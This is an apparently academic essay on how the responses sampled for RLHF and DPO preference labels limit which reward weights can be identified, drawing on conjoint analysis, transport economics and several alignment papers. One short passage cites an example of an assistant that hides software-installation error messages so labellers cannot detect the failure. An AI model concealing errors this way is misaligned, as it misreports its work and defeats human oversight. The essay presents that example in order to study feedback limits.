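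A team can still learn how the prompt changes what people want in a response. In one simulation, Han and colleagues built each response's features from a vector for the prompt, a vector for the response, and the products of their entries. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt's own entries cancel, but the products don't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that such interactions are normal. For example, people want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing. A team can learn that preference from the labels, but not whether people value summaries more than stories.

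### What the pool never varies

If every response in every pool is polite, the politeness entry of every $z$ is zero and the labels provide no information about the weight on politeness. Han and colleagues define the identifiable directions as the span of the differences available within prompts, using the gradients that replace $z$ in DPO. Their guarantees apply only inside that span. They also warn that a pool of near-duplicates can make some directions impossible to learn, no matter how many labels are collected.

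Better selection can't fix this. Let $P$ be the set of attribute differences in the pool and $S$ the subset that a selection rule picks. Then

$$S \subseteq P \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{span}(S) \subseteq \mathrm{span}(P),$$

$$v^\top z = 0 \text{ for all } z \in P \;\Rightarrow\; v^\top z = 0 \text{ for all } z \in S.$$

No selection rule can add a direction that is missing from the pool. Selection can put more labels on a direction that the pool barely covers, and careless selection can lose one that the pool does cover. Sampling a larger pool can add a missing direction, provided that the policy sometimes produces that kind of response.

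The team can identify an attribute's weight even if the attribute varies in only some prompts' pools. For example, if politeness varies in the answers to only a tenth of prompts, those prompts are enough, as long as the weight of politeness is the same for all prompts. If people value politeness more in some contexts than in others, the team needs answers that vary in politeness in each context.

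Responses can vary across a dataset without varying within prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that work-related prompts tend to get formal answers. In the extreme case, every answer to a work prompt is formal and every answer to a casual prompt is informal. Half the responses might then be formal, yet no labeller would choose between a formal and an informal answer. So a team checking whether its data vary enough should look at the differences within pairs.

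### What always varies together

Now suppose that length and completeness both vary, but every long answer is complete and every short answer is incomplete. This is the case $r = 1$ in the two-attribute example. Write $z_L$ and $z_C$ for the two attribute differences. They are equal in every pair, so

$$w_L z_L + w_C z_C = (w_L + w_C)\, z_L.$$

We can estimate only the sum of the weights on length and completeness from the labels, not each weight separately. People who care only about length would produce the same labels as people who care only about completeness.

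The small constant $\lambda$ that keeps the determinant positive adds no evidence. The corresponding penalty on large weights selects the smallest weights that explain the labels, which here split the sum equally. If people care only about completeness, the fitted model will still give half the credit to length. A different penalty would split the credit differently.

### What a full grid supplies

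A full factorial grid rules out these gaps. A grid of $G$ profiles has $G - 1$ independent differences, which equals the number of main effects and interactions when each attribute gets a separate weight for every level after the first. The grid of 27 laptops has 26 independent differences, which match six main effects (two for each of the three attributes), 12 interactions between two attributes and eight interactions among all three. A researcher who uses only a fraction of the grid gives up some interactions, but can choose which ones.

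A policy may never produce a particular combination of attributes, even if no one chose to exclude it. Suppose it never writes long, incomplete answers but does write the other three types. In the earlier calculation, which assumed that length and completeness don't interact, these three types were enough to estimate both weights at 58% of the designed study's D-efficiency. If the attributes might interact, there is a third weight to estimate, and three types of response supply only two independent differences, which are too few to estimate all three weights.

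With the same coding as before, the team can add any multiple of $v = (1, -1, -1)$ to the weights on length, completeness and their interaction without changing the predicted probability for any pair it can form. Adding $v$ once changes the predicted utility difference between a long incomplete answer and a short incomplete one by 4. The team can estimate the effect of length on utility in complete answers from the pairs in its pool. It can assume that the effect is the same in incomplete answers, but it can't test that assumption with its labels.

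### When labels on old texts predict preferences on new ones

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use causal inference, treating the prompt and pair shown to a person as a treatment, as in a drug trial, and the label as its outcome. Each person has a potential label for every pair they could have seen, but researchers observe labels only for the pairs they showed that person. The paper gives conditions under which the observed labels are enough to predict the rest.

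Consistency requires that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that prompt and pair. A misrecorded click would violate it.

Unconfoundedness requires that the pair a person sees be unrelated to how they would judge it. If people who dislike long answers rarely saw any, the labels on long answers would come mostly from people who like them.

These two conditions would be enough if every possible text also had some chance of appearing and the team had unlimited labels on each. In practice, most texts never appear in a dataset, and those that do often get only one label. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add latent sufficiency, which requires some set of features of the prompt and response to capture everything that affects the reward. Two texts with the same features then get the same reward, even if their wording differs.

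The last condition, latent positivity or attribute-combination coverage, requires every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses to occur with positive probability. When all four conditions hold, the probability that someone prefers $y$ to $y'$ equals the average label on pairs with the same features. A team could then predict the preference on a new pair by averaging the labels on old pairs that match it, without assuming any formula for the reward.

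According to the paper, these conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. A team that accepts stronger assumptions about preferences needs less coverage. For example, with one type of prompt and two attributes with two levels each, there are four types of response. Matching requires labels on every pairing of types that the team wants to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, three comparisons are enough if they link all four types, because the other reward differences follow by addition. If the attributes also don't interact, two independent attribute differences are enough, and one type of response can be missing.

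Sufficiency and coverage also conflict. A longer list of attributes is more likely to include everything people care about, but it multiplies the combinations that have to occur. Twenty attributes with two levels each have more than a million combinations, so the average combination has a probability of about one in a million.

As an example of poor coverage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a response that is both succinct and complete, a combination whose probability they describe as close to zero.

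### An experiment with poor coverage

To see how much poor coverage hurts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses from UltraFeedback, which are scored for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score. In each pair, they always labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred, and they broke ties at random.

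The researchers built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, varying the correlation between the two attribute differences from 0 to 0.9. The reward models were small networks that took text embeddings from Llama 3 8B as input and were not given the scores. The researchers tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set, and on opposed pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

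| Correlation in training | Approximate share of opposed pairs in training | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy on opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

(The shares come from the paper's formula for normally distributed differences, $\tfrac12 - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. The real scores will only roughly follow it.)

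Opposed pairs are harder regardless of coverage, because the two attributes partly offset each other and the rewards are closer. This probably explains most of the 4.8-point gap at zero correlation. The last column shows the effect of coverage, with accuracy falling by 6.7 points. That is almost half of the models' advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. The 0.6 row is the realistic one, because the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

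Accuracy on pairs with the same attribute correlation as the training pairs fell by only 1.7 points. When one response is better on both attributes, any pair of positive weights picks the right winner, and at a correlation of 0.9 most pairs have such a response. A team that tests its reward model on held-out pairs from the same sampler may therefore not notice if the weights are wrong.

As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the weights are identifiable from all four training sets. Each set contains opposed pairs, and the accuracy losses come from having too few of them. The models also had to discover the two attributes from the text, so some of the loss may come from learning a blend of truthfulness and instruction-following rather than from weighting them wrongly. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these two explanations.

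### When the people who write the prompts also judge the answers

A dataset might have perfect coverage of attributes and still violate unconfoundedness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other users do. The labels on technical answers then come mostly from people who enjoy such answers. Those labels are weak evidence of how a layperson would react, and drawing more responses to the same prompts wouldn't help.

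The paper studies a more extreme version with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Labellers judged responses for helpfulness in one part of the dataset and for harmlessness in the other, which has different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) had already added synthetic labels for each part based on the other part's objective, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could choose the share of training pairs whose objective matched the prompt type. At 50%, the objective was unrelated to the prompt type, and at 100% the two always matched, as in the original data.

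All the reward models received the objective as an input. The basic model appended it to the text embedding. Another used one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each objective. A third had the same structure, but its training also penalised representations from which a separate network could guess the objective. The interesting test pairs are those where the request and the objective don't match, such as a harmful request judged for helpfulness.

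When the objective and prompt type were unrelated in training, the basic model was right on 60.0% of mismatched pairs and the penalised model on 63.7%. When the two matched in 90% of training pairs, accuracy fell to 55.9% and 58.9%. At 100%, all three models scored between 53.5% and 54.9%, and the penalised model did worst. The better architectures helped only when training included some mismatched pairs.

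This experiment is easier for the models than real use, because a real team usually doesn't know what each user had in mind. The simplest remedy is to assign prompts to labellers at random, which removes the correlation between labeller and prompt. Labellers may still disagree, and the model will then learn some average of their preferences.

### Which ambiguities are harmless

A team doesn't need to recover every detail of the reward if the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the result of using it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by treating an ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits unlimited data leads to the same result in that use.

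They study agents that move through a series of states and receive a reward at each step. A trajectory is the whole sequence, and its return is the total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. This setup applies to a language model if each token counts as a step and the text so far as the state. Labellers compare trajectories, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with returns as the scores.

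The comparisons don't reveal how the return divides among the steps. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ changes the return of a complete trajectory by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, because the other added terms cancel. If $\Phi$ has the same value at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and no comparison changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward function up to this kind of change and arbitrary changes to the reward for steps the agent can never reach.

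*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the result more simply. The choice probabilities determine every trajectory's return up to one additive constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. In RLHF, the constant can differ for each prompt. The theorem also assumes unlimited labels on every pair of possible trajectories, so it describes the best case for a team that labels only some of those pairs.

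The constant for each prompt doesn't affect policy training, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor in the solution to the KL-penalised objective and so cancels. It does matter if the team uses the reward model to find the prompts that its policy answers worst, because scores for different prompts have no common zero.

Doubling every reward leaves the best response unchanged, but it has the same effect on the KL-penalised policy as halving $\beta$, so training moves the policy further from the reference. Labels can reveal the scale of the reward because people are inconsistent. A response that wins 90% of the time has a larger reward advantage than one that wins 60% of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise therefore carry more information about the reward than error-free comparisons, which give only an ordering. An AI judge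 that returns the same verdict every time also gives only an ordering, even if its judgement is poor. The extra information depends on the noise following the Bradley-Terry model, and real labellers' noise may not.

Uncertainty about steps that an agent can't reach is harmless until the agent moves to an environment where it can reach them. A reward model trained on one sampler's responses has the same weakness when it scores kinds of responses that the sampler never produced. The effect on the trained policy depends on whether training leads the policy to produce such responses.

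Labellers can also miss differences that the pair contains. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and hides the error messages. If the labeller sees the same clean output whether the assistant hid an error or did nothing, their choice can't reflect that difference, even though it matters. Even with a correct model of what labellers believe, the feedback can leave a subspace of possible returns undetermined. More varied responses won't help unless labellers can see how they differ on the attribute that matters.

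Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each determines something the other does not.

### How economists handled the same problem

Transport and environmental economists had already encountered this problem with revealed preference data, which record what people actually chose. The market supplies the options, so researchers have no more control over their attributes than an RLHF team has over its samples. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, give the example of travel time and cost, which can be so highly correlated that researchers cannot reliably estimate a weight for either.

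The remedy is to add stated preference data, usually from a survey with designed options, and fit both datasets together. Ben-Akiva and Morikawa proposed a method for doing so in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), which they applied to how commuters choose their mode of travel. With two options, and leaving out the terms that correct for bias in the survey answers, the model is

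$$P_{\text{market}} = \sigma(w^\top z), \qquad P_{\text{survey}} = \sigma(\mu\, w^\top z).$$

The weights are the same in the market and survey data, while $\mu$ allows survey answers to be noisier or more consistent than real choices. If we treat $\mu$ as known, the combined information matrix is $I_{\text{market}} + \mu^2 I_{\text{survey}}$. Neither term can be negative in any direction, so the total is zero in a direction only if both terms are. The survey therefore only needs to provide information in the directions where the market data provide none.

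*Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities* (Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams, 1992 working paper; journal article 1994) applied the idea to recreation in southwestern Alberta. The researchers had data on 730 real trips to lakes and rivers, but some site attributes were so highly correlated that they couldn't separate the effects and had to leave several attributes out of the model. They also surveyed people from the same sample. Each of 413 respondents completed 16 choice sets from an orthogonal design of 64, choosing between a lake or reservoir, a river or stream, and staying at home.

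The joint model estimated weights for attributes that the model of real trips had left out, including terrain, fish size and campsite facilities. Its weights are almost exactly the survey's weights multiplied by a little over four. So the survey, with about 6,600 choices, supplied nearly all the information about how the attributes trade off, and the real trips mainly set the scale. A statistical test that allowed the scales to differ did not reject equal weights in the two datasets, but it covered only two restrictions, so it gives limited support for merging the rest.

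Morikawa and colleagues' application shows that adding a survey to data on real trips isn't enough if the survey doesn't separate the attributes in question. They asked travellers to rank rail, bus and car under a few scenarios, such as more frequent high-grade trains or a 10% cut in rail travel time. The survey let them estimate the appeal of the high-grade trains, which they couldn't do from real trips alone. But the weight on travel time for business trips, which was imprecise when estimated from real trips, remained imprecise in the joint model. The implied value of an hour on a business trip fell from about 1,500 yen to about 560 yen.

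An RLHF team could do the same by adding a small set of edited or handwritten pairs that vary the attributes its samples don't separate. It should also allow for a different scale for these pairs, since people may judge edited text more or less consistently than ordinary responses.

### A combination with a probability of one in a million

A language model ordinarily gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. If a team samples from the full distribution, every combination of attributes that a text can have will therefore occur eventually, so attribute-combination coverage holds almost automatically. Many samplers cut off unlikely tokens, however, which can reduce a tiny probability to zero. Even when coverage holds, a rare combination may not appear in the limited number of samples a team can collect.

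Suppose only one response in a million in the two-attribute example is mixed, meaning short and complete or long and incomplete. Both weights are identifiable, but random pairs would need about 500,000 times as many labels as the designed study to estimate each weight as precisely. If the designed study needs 200 labels, random pairs would need about 100 million.

Selecting pairs from a larger pool, as in the earlier example, reduces the number of labels needed to 400, but those pairs require 200 mixed responses, which take about 200 million draws to get. A well-funded team might be able to generate that many short answers. Finding the 200 mixed responses among them would be harder, because a classifier that wrongly flags one common response in a thousand would flag about 200,000 common responses.

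When mixed responses are this rare, a team with a realistic budget can't estimate these weights, just as it couldn't if mixed responses never occurred. But the team can still try changing the prompt to make them more common. If an instruction to answer in one sentence raised their share to one in a hundred, the team would need only 20,000 draws. Someone has to write the mixed responses when no available sampler can produce them.

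## Estimating attribute weights versus improving the policy

In the two-attribute example at $r = 0.9$, random pairs gave each estimated weight 10.5 times the variance it would have in a designed study. Whether that is a problem depends on what the weights are for. A company planning a new laptop needs accurate estimates of every weight, because the laptop may combine attributes in a way that no current product does. An RLHF team usually wants a better policy, and some errors in the weights don't change what the policy writes.

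### Why the sampling constraint might be mild

One could argue that sampled pairs are all such a team needs:

1. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives no probability to responses that the reference policy can't produce.
2. So errors about the rewards of those responses cost nothing.
3. So pairs sampled from the reference policy cover everything that matters.

The claim about the optimum follows from the formula for $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. For the claim about errors, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove a useful inequality. Write $J(\pi)$ for the value of the objective, $\hat r$ for the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ for the policy that is optimal under $\hat r$, and $e = r - \hat r$ for the error in the learned reward. Then

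$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*,\; y' \sim \hat\pi}\big[\, e(x,y) - e(x,y') \,\big].$$

Errors in the learned reward can make the trained policy worse when the reward is too low for responses that the best policy would give, or too high for responses that the trained policy gives. Errors on responses that neither policy ever gives do no harm, however large they are.

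In the two-attribute example at $r = 1$, the labels can't separate the two weights. But a model that splits the credit wrongly between them still gives the right scores to the only two kinds of response that occur, so training on it produces the right policy. A laptop maker who made the same mistake with the same data would misjudge any new product with only one of the attributes.

The claim about the optimum rules out very little, because it applies only to responses the model can't produce, and a language model gives almost every text some probability. To be useful in practice, the argument must also cover rare responses, and for those it can fail.

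### Rare responses can become common

In the earlier example with $r = 0.9$, 2.5% of the reference policy's responses are short and complete. If people value completeness and dislike length equally, with weights of +1 and −1, a short complete response has a reward of 2, the two common types have a reward of 0, and a long incomplete response has a reward of −2. Labellers would then pick a short complete response over a long complete one 88% of the time.

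With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a short complete response relative to a common one by $e^{2/0.5} = e^4$, or about 55. Short complete responses rise from 2.5% of the response pool to 59% of the optimal policy's output.

The effect is much stronger at $\beta = 0.1$, where the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Even if only one response in two million were short and complete, the optimal policy would produce such responses 99.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% at $\beta = 0.5$. A team could therefore label every pair in a large dataset without seeing the kind of response its policy should give.

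The KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Song and colleagues point out that a policy can stay within a KL limit of $\varepsilon$ and still raise the probability of a response by a factor of about $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is its probability after training. With a limit of 1, a response's probability could rise from one in 220,000 to one in ten. In their summarisation experiments, the trained models ended with KL divergences between 27 and 69, although much of that may have come from small changes spread over many tokens.

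### Errors where labels are scarce

The same arithmetic applies when the reward model is wrong. Suppose it overrates some rare type of response by 2 and scores everything else correctly. At $\beta = 0.1$, a type that made up one response in two million would come to make up nearly all of the output. A test on held-out pairs from the reference policy would almost certainly contain no responses of that type, so it would miss the error. Training finds such errors because it makes high-scoring responses more likely, including overrated ones.

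DPO has a further problem, because its loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues illustrate it with three possible responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of those two. If the policy moves probability from both of them to the third while keeping that ratio fixed, its label predictions don't change. Even if the implicit reward of both seen responses must be within 0.01 of the truth, at $\beta = 0.1$ the policy could still give the third response a probability of $1 - e^{-0.1}$, or 9.5%. Since the reference policy never produces that response, the KL divergence would be infinite and the objective would be minus infinity.

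This is a failure of the training method, since the true optimum gives the third response no probability. Online methods such as PPO avoid it by measuring the KL divergence on fresh samples from the policy being trained, so the penalty increases if the policy starts to produce the third response. The reward model's scores also have to be bounded, because an unbounded reward could outweigh any penalty. Song and colleagues note that developers commonly clip or normalise rewards anyway.

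They turn this difference into two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy, prompt and response,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference, with a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$ that is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$. Let $\epsilon$ be the mean squared error of the reward on responses from the reference policy. The shortfall in the objective is then at most proportional to

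$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\epsilon} \;\text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\epsilon} \;\text{ for online RLHF}.$$

The constants measure how much an average error on reference samples can grow when the policy changes. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Taken literally, that condition is unrealistic for text, because a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and $C_{\text{glo}}$ would have to be at least $10^{30}$. The local constant can also be very large, since a KL limit allows exponential changes in probability.

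A model can still learn about responses it has never seen if they share features with responses it has seen. In one simulation, Song and colleagues gave 100 responses 16 features each and made the reward a weighted sum of the features. The 10,000 training pairs used only 50 of the responses, and the best response was among the other 50. Both DPO and an online method raised the probability of the best response, while lowering the probability of the preferred responses in the training data. In a second simulation, each of 500 responses had its own unrelated reward, and the training pairs covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, even though the training data gave no evidence that those responses were good.

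The data need to cover directions in attribute space but don't have to contain every response. This strengthens the argument for sampled pairs, but the argument now depends on assumptions about the reward, such as no interactions between attributes, that the sampled pairs may not be able to test.

Song and colleagues also tried to fix DPO without collecting more labels. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on existing pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO, and its KL divergence was 49, against 69 for DPO. Its win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work. Unlabelled samples can show that a policy is drifting, but not whether people like its new outputs.

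Labelling new samples as the policy changes can take far fewer samples than training on a fixed dataset. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in rounds, with each round's pairs drawn from the latest policy. As the policy approaches the best one, its samples cover the best policy's responses better, so each round starts from better data than the last. To bring the loss down to $\varepsilon$, training on a fixed dataset needs an extra factor of $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the number of samples, while the on-policy version needs only $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 10,000 and about 4.6. But both versions need enough samples at the start for the first policy to cover the best policy's responses. If good responses are too rare to appear in the first round, later rounds have no improvement to build on.

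### Using a reward model with another policy

The argument for sampled pairs depends on the team using its labels to train one policy from one reference. Teams often reuse preference datasets and reward models with other policies, whose responses may differ from the sampled ones.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C second. The agent goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the worst option. Testing the agent while A was available would not have revealed the mistake.

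Gleave and colleagues propose comparing reward functions directly. Their distance removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as a change of scale, and then measures how well the two rewards correlate over a chosen "coverage distribution" of state changes. They prove that a small distance guarantees a small loss from optimising the wrong reward. The bound on this loss includes a factor $K$, which is large if either reward's optimal policy often makes changes that are rare in the coverage distribution. The guarantee always holds for a uniform distribution over all possible changes, but $K$ can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. In text, every partial response is a state, so the bound would be too loose to be useful. They recommend broad coverage of plausible changes instead.

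A team that expects to reuse its reward model therefore has a goal closer to a conjoint researcher's, or to the one that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set. It can't dismiss an imprecise weight just because its current policy makes little use of that weight.

### Which errors matter to the policy

The discussion so far has only considered whether an error matters. Han and colleagues measure how much each error matters and use that measurement to choose comparison pairs. Their result is for DPO and can be outlined in three steps.

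The first step converts an error in the parameters into a loss in the objective. We can write the true reward in terms of $\pi^*$, as in the derivation of DPO, and substitute it into the objective. This gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the trained policy, $\theta^*$ those of the best one, and $\Delta = \theta - \theta^*$. For a small $\Delta$, the KL divergence is approximately quadratic, so

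$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\theta) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \Delta^\top I_\pi\, \Delta, \qquad I_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[s\, s^\top\big], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big|_{\theta^*}.$$

The matrix $I_\pi$, the Fisher information of the policy, measures how sensitive the policy is to each parameter direction. It is a different matrix from $I(w)$, the information in the labels. If the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features, $I_\pi$ is the covariance of those features across the policy's own responses to a prompt. An error has no effect if it lies in a direction along which those responses don't vary.

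Next comes the size of the parameter errors. Let $D$ be the design, meaning the probability of choosing each available pair, and let $g$ be the gradient that replaces $z$ in DPO. The design's coverage of each direction is

$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pair} \sim D}\big[g\, g^\top\big].$$

This is the average information per label without the factor $p(1-p)$. Han and colleagues assume bounded scores, so that factor stays between some positive number and 0.25, and omitting it changes only the constants. With $n$ labels, the covariance of $\Delta$ is roughly proportional to $\Sigma_D^\dagger / n$. Here $\dagger$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and leaves the others at zero.

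Finally, the expected value of $\Delta^\top I_\pi \Delta$ is the trace of $I_\pi$ times the covariance of $\Delta$. Putting the pieces together,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{\text{constant}}{n}\; \mathrm{tr}\big(I_\pi\, \Sigma_D^\dagger\big).$$

The trace is large when the policy is sensitive to a direction that the pairs barely cover. Han and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times this quantity. They also prove that no other method using the same labels can improve on DPO by more than a constant factor, averaged over plausible values of $\theta^*$. The theorem assumes that the design covers every identifiable direction, because the pseudoinverse would count the error in a missed direction as zero. It also assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the best policy exactly.

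### Back to length and completeness

Random pairs compare much better with the designed study under the trace criterion. Suppose the policy changes little in training, so that we can compute $I_\pi$ from the reference policy. The difference between the features of two independent draws has twice the covariance of a single draw, so random pairs have $\Sigma_D = 2\beta^2 I_\pi$. With two weights, the trace is $1/\beta^2$ for random pairs, whatever the correlation, and $1/(2\beta^2)$ for the designed study. Random pairs therefore need only twice as many labels as the designed study, even at $r = 0.99$, where the variance of each weight's estimate is 100 times as large. Their estimates are poor only where the reference policy's responses hardly vary, and errors there do little harm.

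Suppose that people dislike length, as before, and that training at $\beta = 0.5$ makes short complete responses 59% of the output. If $I_\pi$ is computed from this trained policy, random pairs at $r = 0.9$ need about eight times as many labels as the designed study, because the policy's responses now vary much more in the direction in which the random pairs varied little. The sampling constraint is mild when training changes the policy only slightly, and gets worse as training moves the policy towards responses that used to be rare.

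A team can't compute the best design in advance because $I_\pi$ depends on the best policy. Han and colleagues substitute the reference policy and call the result the plug-in design. They prove that its trace is within a constant factor of the smallest possible one, but the constant depends on how far the reference parameters are from the best ones. In the example, if all four types of response are available, the plug-in design would use 81% of its labels to compare long complete responses with short incomplete ones, and 19% to compare short complete responses with long incomplete ones. If the team had known the best policy, it would have split the labels about 57% to 43%. PILAF, a 2025 method that changes how responses are sampled, also gives more weight to directions that affect the policy.

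### How the plug-in design did in experiments

Han and colleagues began with simulations in which they knew the true reward. In the simplest, each response had its own probability, the reference policy strongly favoured some responses, and rewards differed little. They compared four ways of choosing pairs: the ideal design, the plug-in design, choosing uniformly among all pairs, and sampling responses from the reference policy. The plug-in design did nearly as well as the ideal one. Uniform choice was less efficient but improved with more labels. Sampling from the reference policy did poorly and hardly improved with more labels. A second simulation, in which responses shared features, gave similar results.

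Reference-weighted pairs did poorly in simulations that scored the policy's objective, not the accuracy of the weights, so the result is evidence against the claim that such pairs cover what matters. They also did worse than we would expect from the trace. In the simplest simulation, the trace computed at the reference policy is about the same for reference-weighted and uniform pairs, once we exclude comparisons of a response with itself. But the theorem applies to large samples. With a limited number of comparisons, reference-weighted pairs may include a rare response only once or not at all. If that response wins its only comparison, its fitted reward can be far too high, and the policy will favour it. This would explain the poor results, but Han and colleagues don't test it.

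They then tried two language models. The first was GPT-2-large, fine-tuned on film reviews from IMDb, with a sentiment classifier supplying the reward. They computed the design using the model's internal representation of each response as its features. In one test, repeated 30 times, they generated two responses for each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 pairs to label. In another, repeated 80 times, they generated eight responses for each of 175 prompts and chose one pair per prompt. In both tests, the plug-in design gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baseline.

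The second model was Pythia-2.8B, trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. One run used 80,400 pairs selected from the 160,800 existing pairs, and another used 96,480. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers to 500 test prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset. The plug-in design won more often than the baseline at both budgets and at all three sampling temperatures.

The baselines used whichever pairs came first instead of sampling them at random. In the test with eight responses, the baseline compared the first two, which amounts to a random pair because the draws were independent. For the Anthropic data, it took the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the pool. If the pool kept the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in separate blocks, those first pairs would have had a different mix from the whole, and some of the plug-in design's advantage could come from a better mix.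 A shuffled baseline would settle this. The Anthropic data also has only two responses per prompt, so the experiment tests which prompts to label but does not test choosing pairs from a larger response pool.

The evidence is therefore strongest where the theory's assumptions hold exactly. The IMDb results are encouraging, but they come from a small, old model, a single easily measured attribute and only 175 labels.

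### Why a uniform grid isn't neutral

If samples from the reference policy can miss what matters, a team might prefer pairs that cover every combination of attributes equally. Political scientists have often used this design in conjoint studies, but it can also give misleading answers.

Their studies usually report an average effect: how much a change in one attribute alters the chance of choosing a profile, averaged over the other attributes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, show that the answer depends on which profiles the researcher averages over. Let $\delta(t)$ be the effect of the change when the other attributes take the values $t$, and let $t'$ be any fixed comparison profile. The average over a target population differs from the average over a uniform grid by

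$$\sum_t \big[\delta(t) - \delta(t')\big]\,\big[\Pr{}_{\text{target}}(t) - \Pr{}_{\text{uniform}}(t)\big].$$

If the attribute doesn't interact with any other, the first bracket is always zero and the distribution makes no difference. If it does interact, the distribution can matter, and a uniform grid gives realistic and absurd profiles the same weight. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed articles published in political science journals between 2014 and 2018. Of these, 88% used a uniform distribution, and fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, still drew every level uniformly and independently.

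De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of imaginary political candidates. In races for Congress, the estimated effect of being a woman was almost zero (−0.09 percentage points). But the uniform design made two-thirds of the Republican candidates neutral or pro-choice on abortion. Of 296 real Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, women had a disadvantage as Republicans and an advantage as Democrats. The estimate for presidential candidates changed little, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes in those races.

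A reward model has the same problem if it leaves out an interaction. Suppose that extra length improves a complete answer and makes an incomplete one worse by the same amount, but the reward model has only one weight for length. On a uniform grid, the two effects cancel and the fitted weight is zero. If the model is instead fitted to samples from a policy whose answers are complete 90% of the time, whatever their length, and the effects are small, the weight will be 80% of the effect in complete answers. No single weight is correct, because the effect of length depends on whether the answer is complete. The second weight is more useful for a policy that mostly writes complete answers, but it would become misleading if training made incomplete answers common.

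Large reward models can represent interactions, but they still have to learn them from the pairs, and they too will fit best where pairs are most common. Han and colleagues set this problem aside in their theory by assuming that the model can represent the best policy exactly.

Matching the distribution of profiles also doesn't guarantee realistic choices. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) finds that survey effects can be larger than real-world ones, or have the opposite sign, because a survey changes what people pay attention to. A labeller comparing two answers side by side may likewise notice differences that a user reading one answer would not.

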